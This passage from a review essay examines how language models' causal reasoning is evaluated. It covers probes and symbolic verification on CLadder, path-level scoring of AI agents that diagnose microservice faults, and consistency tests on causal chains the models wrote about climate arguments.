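The answer format also made a large difference. Qwen2.5 7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked to answer yes or no to whether one event caused another, but 98.8% of the time when choosing between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. This comparison gives a stronger reason to distrust a low yes-or-no score because it does not depend on a probe.

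Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their probe may partly have learned to recognise the form of the question, because their paired questions asked whether A causes B and whether B causes A. They therefore wrote stricter questions that separate direct causes from common causes and correlations. On these, the probe and the model's own answers were both right every time for Qwen2.5 14B. This supports the claim that the hidden state contains causal information, but it does not reproduce the gap between the probe and the model's answers. When the researchers left two types of question out of the probe's training, the probe got only 8.3% of one type right, although the model still answered all of them correctly.

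A further experiment tested whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. Removing the relevant component from the hidden state of Qwen2.5 7B eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's responses to a question and to its reversed version, while removing a random component had almost no effect. But adjusting the component without removing it did not reliably change the answer. The information seems to play some part in the model's processing without controlling its final answer.

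These questions state the causal links in the prompt, and the probe recovers only which of two events causes the other. The study is therefore evidence that yes-or-no scores can understate what a model has taken from a question, but not that the model knows the mediators. Reasoning in writing before answering partly fixed the problem for Qwen2.5 7B. Many newer models do this routinely, so the problem may be smaller for them.

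### Correct answers marked wrong

Sometimes a test marks a model's correct answer wrong. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, studied this by having four small models turn CLadder questions into formal expressions. Two expressions can look different and mean the same thing. In the earlier chocolate example, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) equals P(Y = 1) because chocolate has no effect on laureates, but a program that compared their text would treat them as different answers.

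He and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether one expression follows from another under a given causal graph. It uses the do-calculus, a set of three rules that Pearl published in 1995:

- An observation can be added or removed if it makes no difference to the outcome, given the rest of the expression.
- An intervention can be replaced with an observation if the variable and the outcome are connected only through the variable's own effects, given the rest of the expression.
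- An intervention can be added or removed if it has no effect on the outcome, as with chocolate.

The program applies every rule that the graph permits to the model's expression, then does the same to each result. It stops when it reaches the reference answer, has no expressions left to expand, or has taken 20 steps. It made no errors on more than 10,000 artificial pairs of equivalent expressions. The table gives the percentage of the models' CLadder answers that each marking method accepted.

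| Model | Exact text match | GPT-4o as judge | Symbolic verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 60 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemma 7B | 80 | 58 | 84 |

Text matching understated Mistral's accuracy by 36 percentage points but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by only two, because Llama already wrote most answers in the expected form. GPT-4o accepted fewer answers from two of the models than text matching did, so it must have rejected some that matched the reference exactly. This is a reason for caution about the ratings in Sheth and colleagues' study, which used GPT-4 as the judge. But they checked its ratings against those of two human annotators on three graphs, and found correlations of 0.62 and 0.83.

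Symbolic verification can show that an answer follows from a causal graph, but not that the graph describes how the cause produces its effect. He and colleagues had the models write out the graph as well as the expression, and the program does not check whether that graph is correct. If a model leaves out a real common cause, the program may accept a step that is invalid under the true graph.

The program can also help a model correct itself. For example, it warns against holding a mediator fixed when the question is about the total effect, since this blocks part of that effect. After one round of such feedback, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 73% to 93% and Gemma from 84% to 87%. The researchers caution that some of the improvement may come just from asking the model again. They also note that some frontier models already score close to the maximum on CLadder, whose graphs have only a few variables.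 Better marking would reveal little more about those models unless the graphs were larger.

### Where current models do well

Zhao and colleagues report in a September 2026 survey that models including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek are accurate at choosing the likelier cause or effect in a passage of a few sentences. Advanced models also do very well on simple counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have followed if one event had been different. GPT models have been relatively strong at explaining causal relations, and their explanations tend to be complete and detailed. Other results also support the view that models have usable knowledge. Models answer drug questions almost perfectly when the prompt supplies the mechanism, and people who read the climate chains in Allein and colleagues' study generally found them coherent.

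The same survey describes serious weaknesses. Some models infer causes where there are none, perhaps because writers mark causal relations with phrases such as "lead to" and rarely say that two events are unrelated. Accuracy also drops sharply when a long text describes several causes and the model must estimate how much each one contributed. Models may therefore contain information about many individual links and still be unable to identify which ones mattered in a particular case.

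Zhao and colleagues complain that evaluations often score only the final answer, partly because marking intermediate steps is hard to automate. A model can then get credit for an answer it memorised, or lose credit when it had the mechanism right but made a mistake at the end. Symbolic verification avoids some of these problems for formal expressions on small graphs, but no comparable set of rules can check a causal chain written in ordinary prose.

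## The case for judging the path as well as the answer: evidence from software fault diagnosis

The first two views disagree about what models know. On the third view, trust in a model's account of a particular event depends instead on the evidence for each link in it. A model may understand very well how heavy rain floods streets and still be wrong about a street that flooded because a pipe burst.

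Most of the evidence for this view comes from software. A large website usually consists of dozens of small programs, called microservices, which pass requests to one another, and a fault in one can cause a failure several services away. For example, if a database runs out of disk space, the payment service has to wait for it, the checkout page times out waiting for the payment service, and customers see only the checkout page fail. Engineers trace the failure back to the database through a process called root cause analysis. They use telemetry, the records that services produce as they run, such as error messages, measurements of memory use, and traces showing which service called which.

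Language models now do some of this work as agents, which query the telemetry, read the results and decide what to query next. Researchers have usually scored them only on endpoint accuracy, which is whether they name the faulty service.

### Breaking software on purpose

Software suits the third view because researchers can break it deliberately. They fill a disk or slow down a network connection in a copy of the system, then compare the telemetry from before and after. They know the cause because they created it, and they can trace its effects forward to the symptom. This is an intervention in the sense introduced earlier, and few other subjects allow one so easily. Researchers still need some judgement to establish the reference path, since telemetry may show that two services slowed down without showing that one slowed the other.

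Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, injected 9,152 faults into TrainTicket, an imitation ticket-booking site with 50 services. They kept the 1,430 faults that made the site noticeably worse for users.

The researchers built this collection of faults because older ones were too easy. They had tested a simple rule that picks the service with the most alerts. On one older set of 45 faults, the rule named the right service 93% of the time, against 87% for a specialised diagnosis program. It worked because the broken service usually had the most conspicuous symptoms. The rule does not trace the steps from cause to effect, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a more sophisticated program does. On the new faults, 11 specialised programs averaged only 21%.

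### Right service, no route to the symptom

Language models initially did poorly at diagnosing software faults. The best model that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *OpenRCA* solved 11.34% of 335 software failures. This score does not depend on the model's account of how the fault spread. The agent supplied with OpenRCA has the model work through large volumes of raw telemetry, which *EviRCA* (2026) describes as costly and unstable. EviRCA instead uses an ordinary program to extract the relevant evidence before the model reasons about it.

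Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, added the missing reference paths. They worked forwards from each injected fault to establish how it reached the symptom, and tested 11 frontier models on 500 cases in June 2026. On average, the models found the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct root cause in 76.0%, and in 61.5% they also connected it to the symptom by a verified path. The share of these partly correct diagnoses that lacked a verified path was therefore:

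(76.0 − 61.5) / 76.0 = 0.19

So in about a fifth of the cases where a model found a faulty service, it did not show how that service caused the failure. Fang and colleagues call this an ungrounded diagnosis. The large gap between 20.7% and 76.0% suggests one way this could happen. An answer that names the faulty service along with two healthy ones counts towards the higher figure but not the lower, so a model can get credit for finding the faulty service by listing several possible ones.

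*OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* (OperationsPAI, 2026), a related collection of 635 cases, shows the kind of record the researchers can check a model's answer against. In one case, the fault overloads the search service's processor on an imitation hotel-booking site, and alarms go off in both the search service and the customer-facing front end. The case file includes the injected fault, a graph of the alarms, a verified causal chain, and telemetry from before and after the fault. A model that identified the search service without connecting it to the front end would be right about the source of the fault but would not fully explain its effects.

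### Scoring services and links

The 61.5% figure reflects only whether a verified path exists, so it doesn't show how much of the route the models got right. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) measured this with two scores. Both treat a path as a graph whose nodes are services and whose edges are the links between them.

Node F1 = 2 × services in both paths / (services in the model's path + services in the reference path)

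Edge F1 = 2 × links in both paths / (links in the model's path + links in the reference path)

Each score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two paths have nothing in common. For example, a fault might spread from A to B to C to D, while the model outputs the path A to C to D.

| | Reference path | Model's path | In both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | A, B, C, D | A, C, D | 3 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
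| Links | A→B, B→C, C→D | A→C, C→D | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The model has the right root cause and the right symptom, and it has found three of the four services. It has only one of the three links. A model that answered A→C→B→D would do even worse on links, with a node F1 of 1 and an edge F1 of 0, because it would have every service but no correct link. (Whether a skipped step such as A→C deserves the same penalty as a false one is a general problem in scoring chains.)

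The example also shows why edge F1 will usually be lower than node F1. A link can be right only if the services at both ends are right, so missing one service in the middle of a path means missing two links. The gap between the two scores therefore comes partly from how they are calculated, and edge F1 itself is more informative than the size of the gap.

Lu and colleagues worked out the reference path for each of 500 TrainTicket faults, using the injection records, the telemetry and a map of which services call which. Two reviewers then accepted or rejected each path, and agreed on 97.4% of them. The researchers ran nine agent frameworks, the programs that control how a model investigates, with Qwen 3.5 Plus. They also ran one framework, ThinkDepth.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. Each of the ten combinations ran on all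 500 faults, for a total of 5,000 runs. At the end of each run, the agent reported a root cause and a graph of how the fault had spread.

The table shows six of the ten combinations. Depth is the number of steps on the shortest route from the root cause to the service that raised the alarm.

| Framework and model | Root cause correct (%) | Node F1 when correct | Edge F1 when correct | Depth 2 (%) | Depth 4 (%) | Depth 5 (%) |
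|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 53.3 | 40.4 | 42.9 |
| OpenRCA's agent, Qwen | 46.6 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |
| AIQ, Qwen | 77.6 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 86.8 | 59.6 | 42.9 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 89.5 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 85.5 | 66.0 | 57.1 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 85.7 |

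Even when the root cause was right, edge F1 never averaged more than 0.67, the score a model would get by reporting three links where there are three and getting two right. The mABC framework scored 0.15 on its correct diagnoses, so an engineer who accepted one would have learned almost nothing reliable about how the fault spread.

The two ThinkDepth.ai rows differ only in the model. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet raised the share of correct root causes from 79.2% to 90.0%, but edge F1 on the correct cases rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. The stronger model found more causes but described the paths from them about as accurately as the weaker one. These results suggest that researchers can't infer path accuracy from endpoint accuracy and need to build reference paths to measure it.

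Depth affected Qwen more than Sonnet. Qwen fell from 89.5% at two steps to 57.1% at five in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and from 85.5% to 57.1% in ThinkDepth.ai. Sonnet stayed between 85.7% and 96.8% across those depths. The five-step figures are less reliable, because every one is a multiple of 1/21, which suggests that only 21 faults were that deep. On that count, Qwen in ThinkDepth.ai got 12 right and Sonnet got 18. The difference at four steps, 66.0% against 96.8%, appears to rest on 94 faults and is much better evidence that the stronger model handles longer chains.

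### Where the investigations went wrong

Lu and colleagues also examined how the agents reached their answers. Sonnet followed up at least some of the relevant evidence from its previous query in 54.3% of rounds, compared with 24.9% for Qwen. Sonnet measured the resources of particular services, such as memory, in 82.8% of its runs, while Qwen did so in 16.6% and spent more of its time searching error messages and call records. Searching longer did not help by itself. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai averaged 50.7 rounds of queries in failed runs and 43.1 in successful ones, presumably in part because hard faults take longer.

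Two of the researchers read all 154 ThinkDepth.ai runs that ended with the wrong root cause. They sorted the mistakes into three groups: the agent never gathered the decisive evidence, it gathered the evidence but misread it, or its reasoning was unsupported more generally. For some of the most common mistakes, the table gives the percentage of each model's failed runs that contained each one. A run could contain several mistakes.

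| Family | Mistake | Sonnet, 50 runs | Qwen, 104 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not gathered | Claimed a link between two services without testing it | 54.0 | 68.3 |
| Evidence not gathered | Did not check the resources or restarts of named services | 34.0 | 63.5 |
| Evidence not gathered | Did not compare with the period before the fault | 26.0 | 51.9 |
| Evidence misread | Misread which service a record described | 86.0 | 61.5 |
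| Evidence misread | Put too much trust in the most conspicuous signal | 42.0 | 32.7 |
| Evidence misread | Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0 | 44.2 |
| Unsupported reasoning | Invented a kind of cause outside the permitted list | 82.0 | 20.2 |
| Unsupported reasoning | Kept an early guess despite later evidence | 28.0 | 34.6 |

Two of these mistakes are failures to trace a mechanism. In more than half of each model's failed runs, the agent asserted a link it had never tested. The other mistake, misreading which service a record describes, can reverse cause and effect. When the payment service waits for the database, the payment service's own records show slow requests, and an agent that takes them at face value will blame the payment service instead of the database. This mistake appeared in 86.0% of Sonnet's failed runs and 61.5% of Qwen's, but Sonnet failed half as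 often, so the counts were about 43 and 64.

Lu and colleagues built an add-on called DiagGuard to see whether correcting these habits would help. Before the investigation begins, DiagGuard gives the agent a list of checks and a summary of what the telemetry contains. Before the agent commits to an answer, DiagGuard makes it reconcile that answer with the evidence it has gathered. They tested DiagGuard on two other collections of faults from *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), using six frameworks with Qwen and with Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, another model from February 2026.

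Root-cause accuracy improved in all 14 combinations, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. Twelve combinations used only 57 faults, so the smallest gain amounts to two extra correct answers. mABC with Doubao, which started at 3.5%, gained the most. In the more careful test, with 400 faults and five repeated runs, ThinkDepth.ai with Doubao rose from 43.5% to 52.5%. Extra computation does not obviously explain the improvement, because the version with the checks but no data summary used the most text and gained the least.

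DiagGuard also improved the paths. On the set of 57 faults, edge F1 rose in 11 of 12 combinations, and the typical gain was 0.10. The share of runs with an untested link fell from 57.3% to 44.7%. But there was no significant drop in how often agents misread which service a record described. Making an agent collect more evidence seems easier than making it interpret the evidence correctly.

### A possible route may not be the actual one

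A path score can be no more accurate than the reference path it uses. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) reports 48,000 diagnoses by six open models from 2024 and 2025, the smallest being Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and the largest Command R+ (104 billion). The researchers gave each model a set of alerts and either a map of the system or tools for exploring one. For every hypothesis, they checked whether the model's path was a valid route on the map.

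This is a weaker requirement than matching the route the fault took. In one set-up, on an imitation shop with 148 faults, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) gave a valid route with its first hypothesis 54% of the time but named the right location only 4% of the time. Nearly all of its valid routes must therefore have started in the wrong place. Similarly, a chain of causal statements can be true in general without describing what happened in a particular case.

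The study also catalogued 16 reasoning failures. GPT-5 checked 3,073 of the runs for them, and two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 30. Four of the failures were each associated with at least a 45% lower chance of a correct diagnosis: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, selecting evidence arbitrarily, and not revising a belief that later evidence contradicted. This does not prove that better reasoning would have corrected the diagnoses, because hard faults may cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answers.

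Relying on insufficient evidence was associated with slightly better results. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring method. Each model had to offer three hypotheses and got credit if any was right, so even a model that was confident in its first hypothesis had to add weaker ones.

These models, too, sometimes did better with less evidence. When the researchers withheld the alerts about calls between services, the share of valid paths typically rose, by as much as 28 percentage points. The models had focused on which service called which and neglected other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

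### Lucky guesses

An agent can report the right path without inspecting any evidence for it. Lu and colleagues' scores would not show this, because they compare only the reported graph with the reference path. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, November 2026) recorded which items an agent had inspected.

The running example is a company dashboard that shows daily revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million. A table of exchange rates is supplying the previous day's rates. The payments table uses them to convert each payment into dollars, and a revenue table adds up the payments for the dashboard. Nothing crashes or displays an error message. The evidence path consists of the three tables, and an agent's coverage is the share of them that it inspected. One agent inspects all three and blames the exchange rates. Another inspects only one and reaches the same conclusion. Because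 the second agent is right but covered less than half of the path, its answer counts as a lucky guess.

The researchers tested seven commercial models available by early July 2026, running each twice on 64 tasks. Accuracy averaged 48%, ranging from 19.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 68.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, 18% of each model's correct answers were lucky guesses. This share was similar for the most and least accurate models, at 14.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

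"Lucky guess" may be too harsh a name. All 75 lucky guesses came from tasks where something had visibly failed, such as a test or a build, and none came from the 105 correct diagnoses of silent faults like the one in the exchange-rate example. In an earlier trial with renamed database columns, the error message revealed the offending column, and GPT-5 found the cause every time while inspecting an average of 37% of the evidence path. An engineer who read that message would probably go straight to the column too. The message is evidence, and acting on it is a sound shortcut on these tasks. It would be less sound where an error message names a service that is only waiting for another service.

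Kwok and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They accept only one evidence path per task, and on seven of the 64 tasks an agent could follow a legitimate shorter route and still fall below the threshold. An agent can also open every table on the path without using what is in them, because coverage records only what it inspected. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, which supplied DiagGuard's test faults, has a stricter design. It attaches 661 checkpoints to the causal chains of 103 faults, and nearly all the checkpoints include a number. An agent that blames slow requests has to match the numerical condition for the delay, which is harder to do by guessing.

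Rewarding supported answers in training can make agents more accurate as well as more careful. Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B by having it attempt each task several times and reinforcing the attempts that reached the right answer and covered more of the evidence. On about 500 new tasks, its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the supported share of its correct answers rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. When the model was trained to imitate the reference paths instead, accuracy fell to 17.1%, and about half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Rewarding evidence did not always help, since a related training method left the same model's accuracy on the main 64 tasks unchanged at 3.9%.

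### Whether engineers need the path

During an outage, an engineer may reasonably care only about which service to fix. *KRCA* (2026) describes a diagnosis system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that handled more than 2,000 alerts a day between October 2025 and March 2026. Its developers judged it on whether it named the right service and type of failure, which it did in 82% of incidents. They report that it substantially reduced the work of diagnosis, which had taken an average of about 52 minutes per failure. Some new tests take the same approach. ITBench-AA, which Hugging Face hosts, scores only the root causes a model names and gives no credit if the model misses any.

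An engineer who receives a diagnosis doesn't know whether it belongs to the 82% or the other 18%. If the model also states the path, the engineer can check it. For example, if the model blames the database for the failing checkout page, the payment service should have requests waiting for the database, which the engineer can check with a single query. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that such checks would catch many errors. For ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen, edge F1 averaged 0.66 when the root cause was right and 0.33 when it was wrong, so wrong diagnoses had many more false or missing links.

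A second reply to the third view is that engineers can test a diagnosis by trying the repair. In *Executable Ground Truth*, Dhatri C and Yashwanth had agents edit the faulty program, then ran the system to see whether the failure still occurred, so no one had to grade an explanation. Three frontier models with reasoning switched on repaired all five incidents, and three without it repaired one each. A successful repair is strong evidence for a diagnosis, though it can mislead if it only removes the symptom. For example, giving the checkout page longer to respond might stop the time-outs while the disk stayed full.

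Even an unproven causal chain can help with repairs. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) describes a system that compares passing and failing runs of a program and lists the differences in the order they occur. The system observes these differences directly but does not verify that one causes the next. It gives the list to a repair agent as evidence, and running the program's tests can then show whether the repair works.

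A causal path needs more support when a wrong diagnosis would do more harm. If an agent is editing a copy of a program, a bad repair wastes a few minutes and the tests will probably expose it. But before engineers try to repair a live system by deleting a table of corrupted payments, they need to know that the corruption started in that table.

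## Whether models stand by the causal chains they write

Engineers can check a model's diagnosis against telemetry, but most causal claims that people argue about, such as that deforestation leads to monoculture, leave no record of the steps in between. Researchers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with the chain it wrote. A model that writes "heavy rain → flooding" as part of a chain should answer yes when asked whether heavy rain causes flooding, and probably no when asked whether flooding causes heavy rain. If a model answers no when asked about its own links one at a time, readers have little reason to accept them, though a chain that passes this test can still be false.

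Allein and colleagues ran this kind of test on nine models in October 2025, using claims from online arguments about climate change. The models mostly affirmed the causal links they had written, but they also affirmed about half of them with cause and effect reversed. Allein and colleagues concluded that the models' judgements rest mainly on "associative pattern matching rather than genuine causal reasoning". They kept that conclusion when they published the study at a conference in May 2026. The models were inconsistent, but several other explanations fit that about as well.

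### Writing the chains

Specialists in argumentation had picked out 276 cause-effect pairs by hand, 95 from Reddit and 181 from X, and rewritten each cause and effect as a short noun phrase. The messages came from both climate sceptics and believers. One person wrote that additional carbon dioxide in the air had promoted plant growth around the world. The specialists rewrote the cause as "excess of CO2" and the effect as "increase in global plant biomass".

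The prompt defined a causal chain and told the model to write every possible one from the cause to the effect, with one noun phrase per step. The researchers gave no examples, because examples might have suggested how many chains to write or how long to make them. They also gave the models no documents to consult, since they wanted to test stored knowledge. One of the chains for the plant pair was:

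excess of CO2 → global warming → melting permafrost → increased nutrient availability → increased plant growth → increase in global plant biomass

Another chain ran through rainfall, and a third ran through humidity and photosynthesis. None of the three chains that the researchers print takes the most direct route, in which plants use the extra carbon dioxide itself for photosynthesis.

The table combines the results for Reddit and X.

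| Model | Chains | Links | Links per chain | Most chains for one pair | Longest chain, in links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron | 4,430 | 20,991 | 4.7 | 173 | 16 |
| o1 | 2,554 | 10,975 | 4.3 | 29 | 11 |
| Mixtral | 1,791 | 9,390 | 5.2 | 28 | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,744 | 8,506 | 4.9 | 11 | 15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,443 | 6,757 | 4.7 | 8 | 11 |
| o1-mini | 1,410 | 5,542 | 3.9 | 10 | 24 |
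| GPT-4o | 1,359 | 6,438 | 4.7 | 17 | 21 |
| Phi 4-mini | 1,257 | 12,819 | 10.2 | 68 | 523 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1,107 | 5,937 | 5.4 | 7 | 22 |

Most models averaged between four and nine chains per pair, with four or five links in each. Two sometimes produced far more. Nemotron wrote 173 chains for a single pair, and Phi 4-mini, a small model, wrote one "chain" of 523 links. Together these two models produced 39% of all the links, so any figure pooled across models would depend heavily on them. The three models that reason at length before answering (o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek R1) did not stand out in the number or length of their chains. For most models, pairs with more chains tended to have shorter ones.

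The counts for the individual models add up to 17,095 chains and 87,355 links. The first version of the study gave totals of 16,230 chains and 83,688 links, which leave out the 865 chains and 3,667 links that o1 wrote for the Reddit pairs. A revision from March 2026 removes the incorrect totals and keeps the counts for each model.

All nine models are old by late 2026. A follow-up paper, *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (Allein and Moens, 2026), used the same pairs and models and lists the exact model versions. The "o1" is a preview from September 2024, and the GPT-4o version dates from November 2024.

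The prompt also affects what the later checks can show. Its wording assumes that the cause leads to the effect, so a model may write a chain for a false claim simply because it was told to write one. The instruction to list every possible chain also encourages doubtful ones. If a model includes a weak link for completeness and later rejects it, the inconsistency is fairly harmless.

### Four questions about each link

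The researchers split the chains into links and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. For a link from heavy rain to flooding, the four questions would be:

- Does heavy rain cause flooding?
- Is flooding caused by heavy rain?
- Does flooding cause heavy rain?
- Is heavy rain caused by flooding?

The first two questions are about the link as the model wrote it, one in the active voice and one in the passive. The last two are about the reverse. The model got each question separately, without the rest of the chain, and could answer only yes or no.

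When asked the active question about their own links, models answered yes for most of them. The reasoning models scored about the same as the others. Allein and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understood the task. The result is weak evidence of anything more, because a model that answered yes to every question would get a perfect score.

The active question about the reversed link tests that. The models did badly on it, saying yes to about 50% of reversed links.

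The third check compared the active and passive wordings, which mean the same thing and should get the same answer. The researchers used two measures of disagreement:

Hamming distance = links with different answers / all links

Jaccard dissimilarity = links with different answers / links with at least one yes

On forward links, disagreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 across the models, datasets and measures. On reversed links it ranged from 0.25 to 0.51.

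These ranges are harder to compare because they mix the two measures. Suppose a model changes its answer on 10 links out of 100. If it says yes to 90 links under each wording, the Hamming distance is 0.10 and the Jaccard dissimilarity is 10/95, or 0.11. If it says yes to only 50 under each wording, the Hamming distance is still 0.10, but the Jaccard dissimilarity rises to 10/55, or 0.18. So Jaccard dissimilarity would be higher on reversed links even if models changed their answers equally often.

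The rise is still real. Jaccard dissimilarity can never be lower than Hamming distance, because it divides the same number of changed answers by a smaller or equal total. Therefore, no model changed more than 24% of its answers on forward links or fewer than 25% on reversed links. The top figure of 0.51 must be a Jaccard score. If a model called half of the reversed links causal under each wording, that score would mean that 34% of its answers changed.

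### Judging by the order of events

Allein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to position heuristics, which infer causes from word order. This is plausible because writers often put the cause first.

The main evidence that models can learn such a shortcut comes from Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*. They invented 100 events with names such as "event1", so that the model's earlier training could not have covered them. They then trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on tens of thousands of short descriptions of which event came before which. In one version of the training text, the earlier event always appeared first, as in "event1 preceded event2". In another, it always appeared second, as in "event2 followed event1", which means the same thing.

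The researchers then tested whether the model could identify the true causal relation between two events. They compared the probabilities it assigned to three statements: that the first event caused the second, that the second caused the first, and that neither caused the other.

| Order in training | Correct when the test statement names the cause first (%) | Correct when it names the effect first (%) |
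|---|---|---|
| Cause first | 92.6 | 1.9 |
| Effect first | 0 | 100 |

The model had learned the order of the names and ignored the difference between "preceded" and "followed". When Joshi and colleagues varied the order in as little as 10% of the training data, the model relied less on the order of the names. But it then wrongly assumed that an earlier event causes a later one.

Ordinary text varies the order, since people write "the flood was caused by heavy rain" as well as "heavy rain caused the flood". The experiment therefore shows what a model learns from unusually uniform text, so the effect should be smaller in a model with normal training. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) gives some evidence that it persists. The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on passages that mentioned either the cause or the effect first. Some did significantly worse when the effect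 came first, especially when the passage only implied a causal relation.

### What each explanation predicts

If models answered the four climate questions by a position heuristic, or by association alone, their answers should follow a recognisable pattern. A model using a position heuristic might accept a statement if it names the events in the order the model has usually seen them, as Llama 2 did in Joshi and colleagues' experiment, or it might treat whichever event the question names first as the cause. The table shows the answers each approach would give, assuming that heavy rain causes flooding, that flooding does not cause heavy rain, and that texts usually mention the rain first.

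| Question | Knows the direction | Association only | Familiar order | First event is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does heavy rain cause flooding? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is flooding caused by heavy rain? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Does flooding cause heavy rain? | no | yes | no | yes |
| Is heavy rain caused by flooding? | no | yes | yes | no |

None of the columns matches the results. A model that said yes to any two associated events would affirm all the reversed links and never change its answer when the wording changed, but the models affirmed half of those links and did change some answers. A model using either form of the position heuristic would change its answer on every link, but the models did so much more often on reversed links than on forward ones.

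A mixture could produce the observed results. For example, a model might know the direction of familiar links and rely on word order for the rest. The study can't confirm this because both of its measures count how many answers changed without recording which way they changed. Knowing that would help distinguish between the explanations. If models preferred the familiar order, they would say yes to reversed links more often in the passive voice than in the active. If they took the first event as the cause, they would say yes more often in the active. If they were unsure, the changes would go both ways about equally.

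The researchers also did not ask about pairs of unrelated events, such as ocean acidification and traffic accidents. A model that judges by association should say no to these, while a model that tends to say yes to any question would affirm many of them. The second model's score on reversed links would reflect its habit of agreeing, not how it judges causes.

The yes-or-no format could also have caused some of the errors. As described earlier, Qwen2.5 7B did far better on causal questions when it chose between two arrows than when it answered yes or no. Ding and Zhang also checked whether their probe, which reads the causal direction from a model's hidden state, was only detecting words such as "cause" and "affect". In Qwen2.5 14B, the probe still recognised every direct link in a small set of descriptions without such words, so at least one model from the same period held information about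 direction that did not depend on causal wording. Nobody has tried the arrow format on the climate links, but it would be easy to do.

### Changing an answer without noticing the wording

People who are unsure of something may answer differently when asked twice, even if the question is identical. The same could be true of models. Suppose a model says yes to a question with probability p, and that the wording makes no difference to p. The chance that it gives different answers to two versions of the question is:

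2 × p × (1 − p)

The answers differ 18% of the time if p is 0.9 and 50% of the time if p is 0.5. Wording doesn't affect this imaginary model's answers, yet the model would seem much more sensitive to wording on reversed links than on forward ones, only because its answers on reversed links are less certain. Both figures are near the ranges that Allein and colleagues found.

The models answered questions about reversed links more consistently than coin tosses would. Coin tosses would produce a Jaccard dissimilarity of 0.67, and no model scored above 0.51. The models must have answered consistently about some reversed links and inconsistently about others.

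A researcher could separate indecision from sensitivity to wording by asking each question several times in the same words and measuring how often the answer changed. Only changes beyond that rate would be due to the rewording. Allein and colleagues ran each setting once because of the cost, so their study lacks this baseline. In the follow-up, Allein and Moens ran six of the nine models at a setting that adds some randomness to their output. If the first study used the same setting, that randomness would cause part of the disagreement.

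An answer that changes with the wording is unreliable whether the model is using a heuristic or has no settled answer, so the distinction may not matter much to someone who relies on its answers. But it does affect the remedy. Asking several times and taking the majority answer would help if the model has no settled answer, whereas a model that follows word order would give the same wrong answer each time.

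### Links that run in both directions

The argument so far relies on reversed links being false, but in climate science many are true. Melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight and cause warming that melts more ice. A model is therefore correct if it says both that warming melts ice and that melting ice causes warming.

Allein and colleagues acknowledge this and give another example. Harm to trees can cause pollution, because losing forests leads to soil erosion, which washes sediment into rivers. Pollution can also harm trees, because dirty air damages them. "Pollution" refers to water in the first case and air in the second. A model given only the two noun phrases cannot determine which is meant, so it is reasonable for it to answer yes to both questions.

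How far this justifies the models' answers depends on how many of the links run both ways. If about half do, accepting half of the reversed links could be entirely correct. The follow-up study, which allows a rough estimate of the number, compared the models' links with reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. For this study, by Allein and Moens, two annotators extracted 653 cause-effect pairs from 170 statements in the reports. Joining these pairs into paths gave 1,560 direct and indirect relations.

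A program then looked for each of the models' links in this collection. It could check a link only if both events closely resembled events from the reports and a path ran between them in at least one direction. Of 76,812 links that the nine models proposed for the X pairs, only 545 (0.7%) met these conditions. The reports supported the models' direction for 519 of these links and the reverse for the other 26, or about 5%. For the Reddit pairs, the program could check 141 links, and the reports supported the models' direction for 140.

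The 5% figure includes links that run both ways, because Allein and Moens counted a link as invalid whenever the reports supported its reverse, even if they also supported the link itself. On this evidence, feedback loops are far too rare to explain why models affirmed half of the reversed links. The collection has only 170 statements, which would not mention every feedback loop, so the true share of two-way links is probably higher than 5%. It would have to be ten times higher to account for the models' answers.

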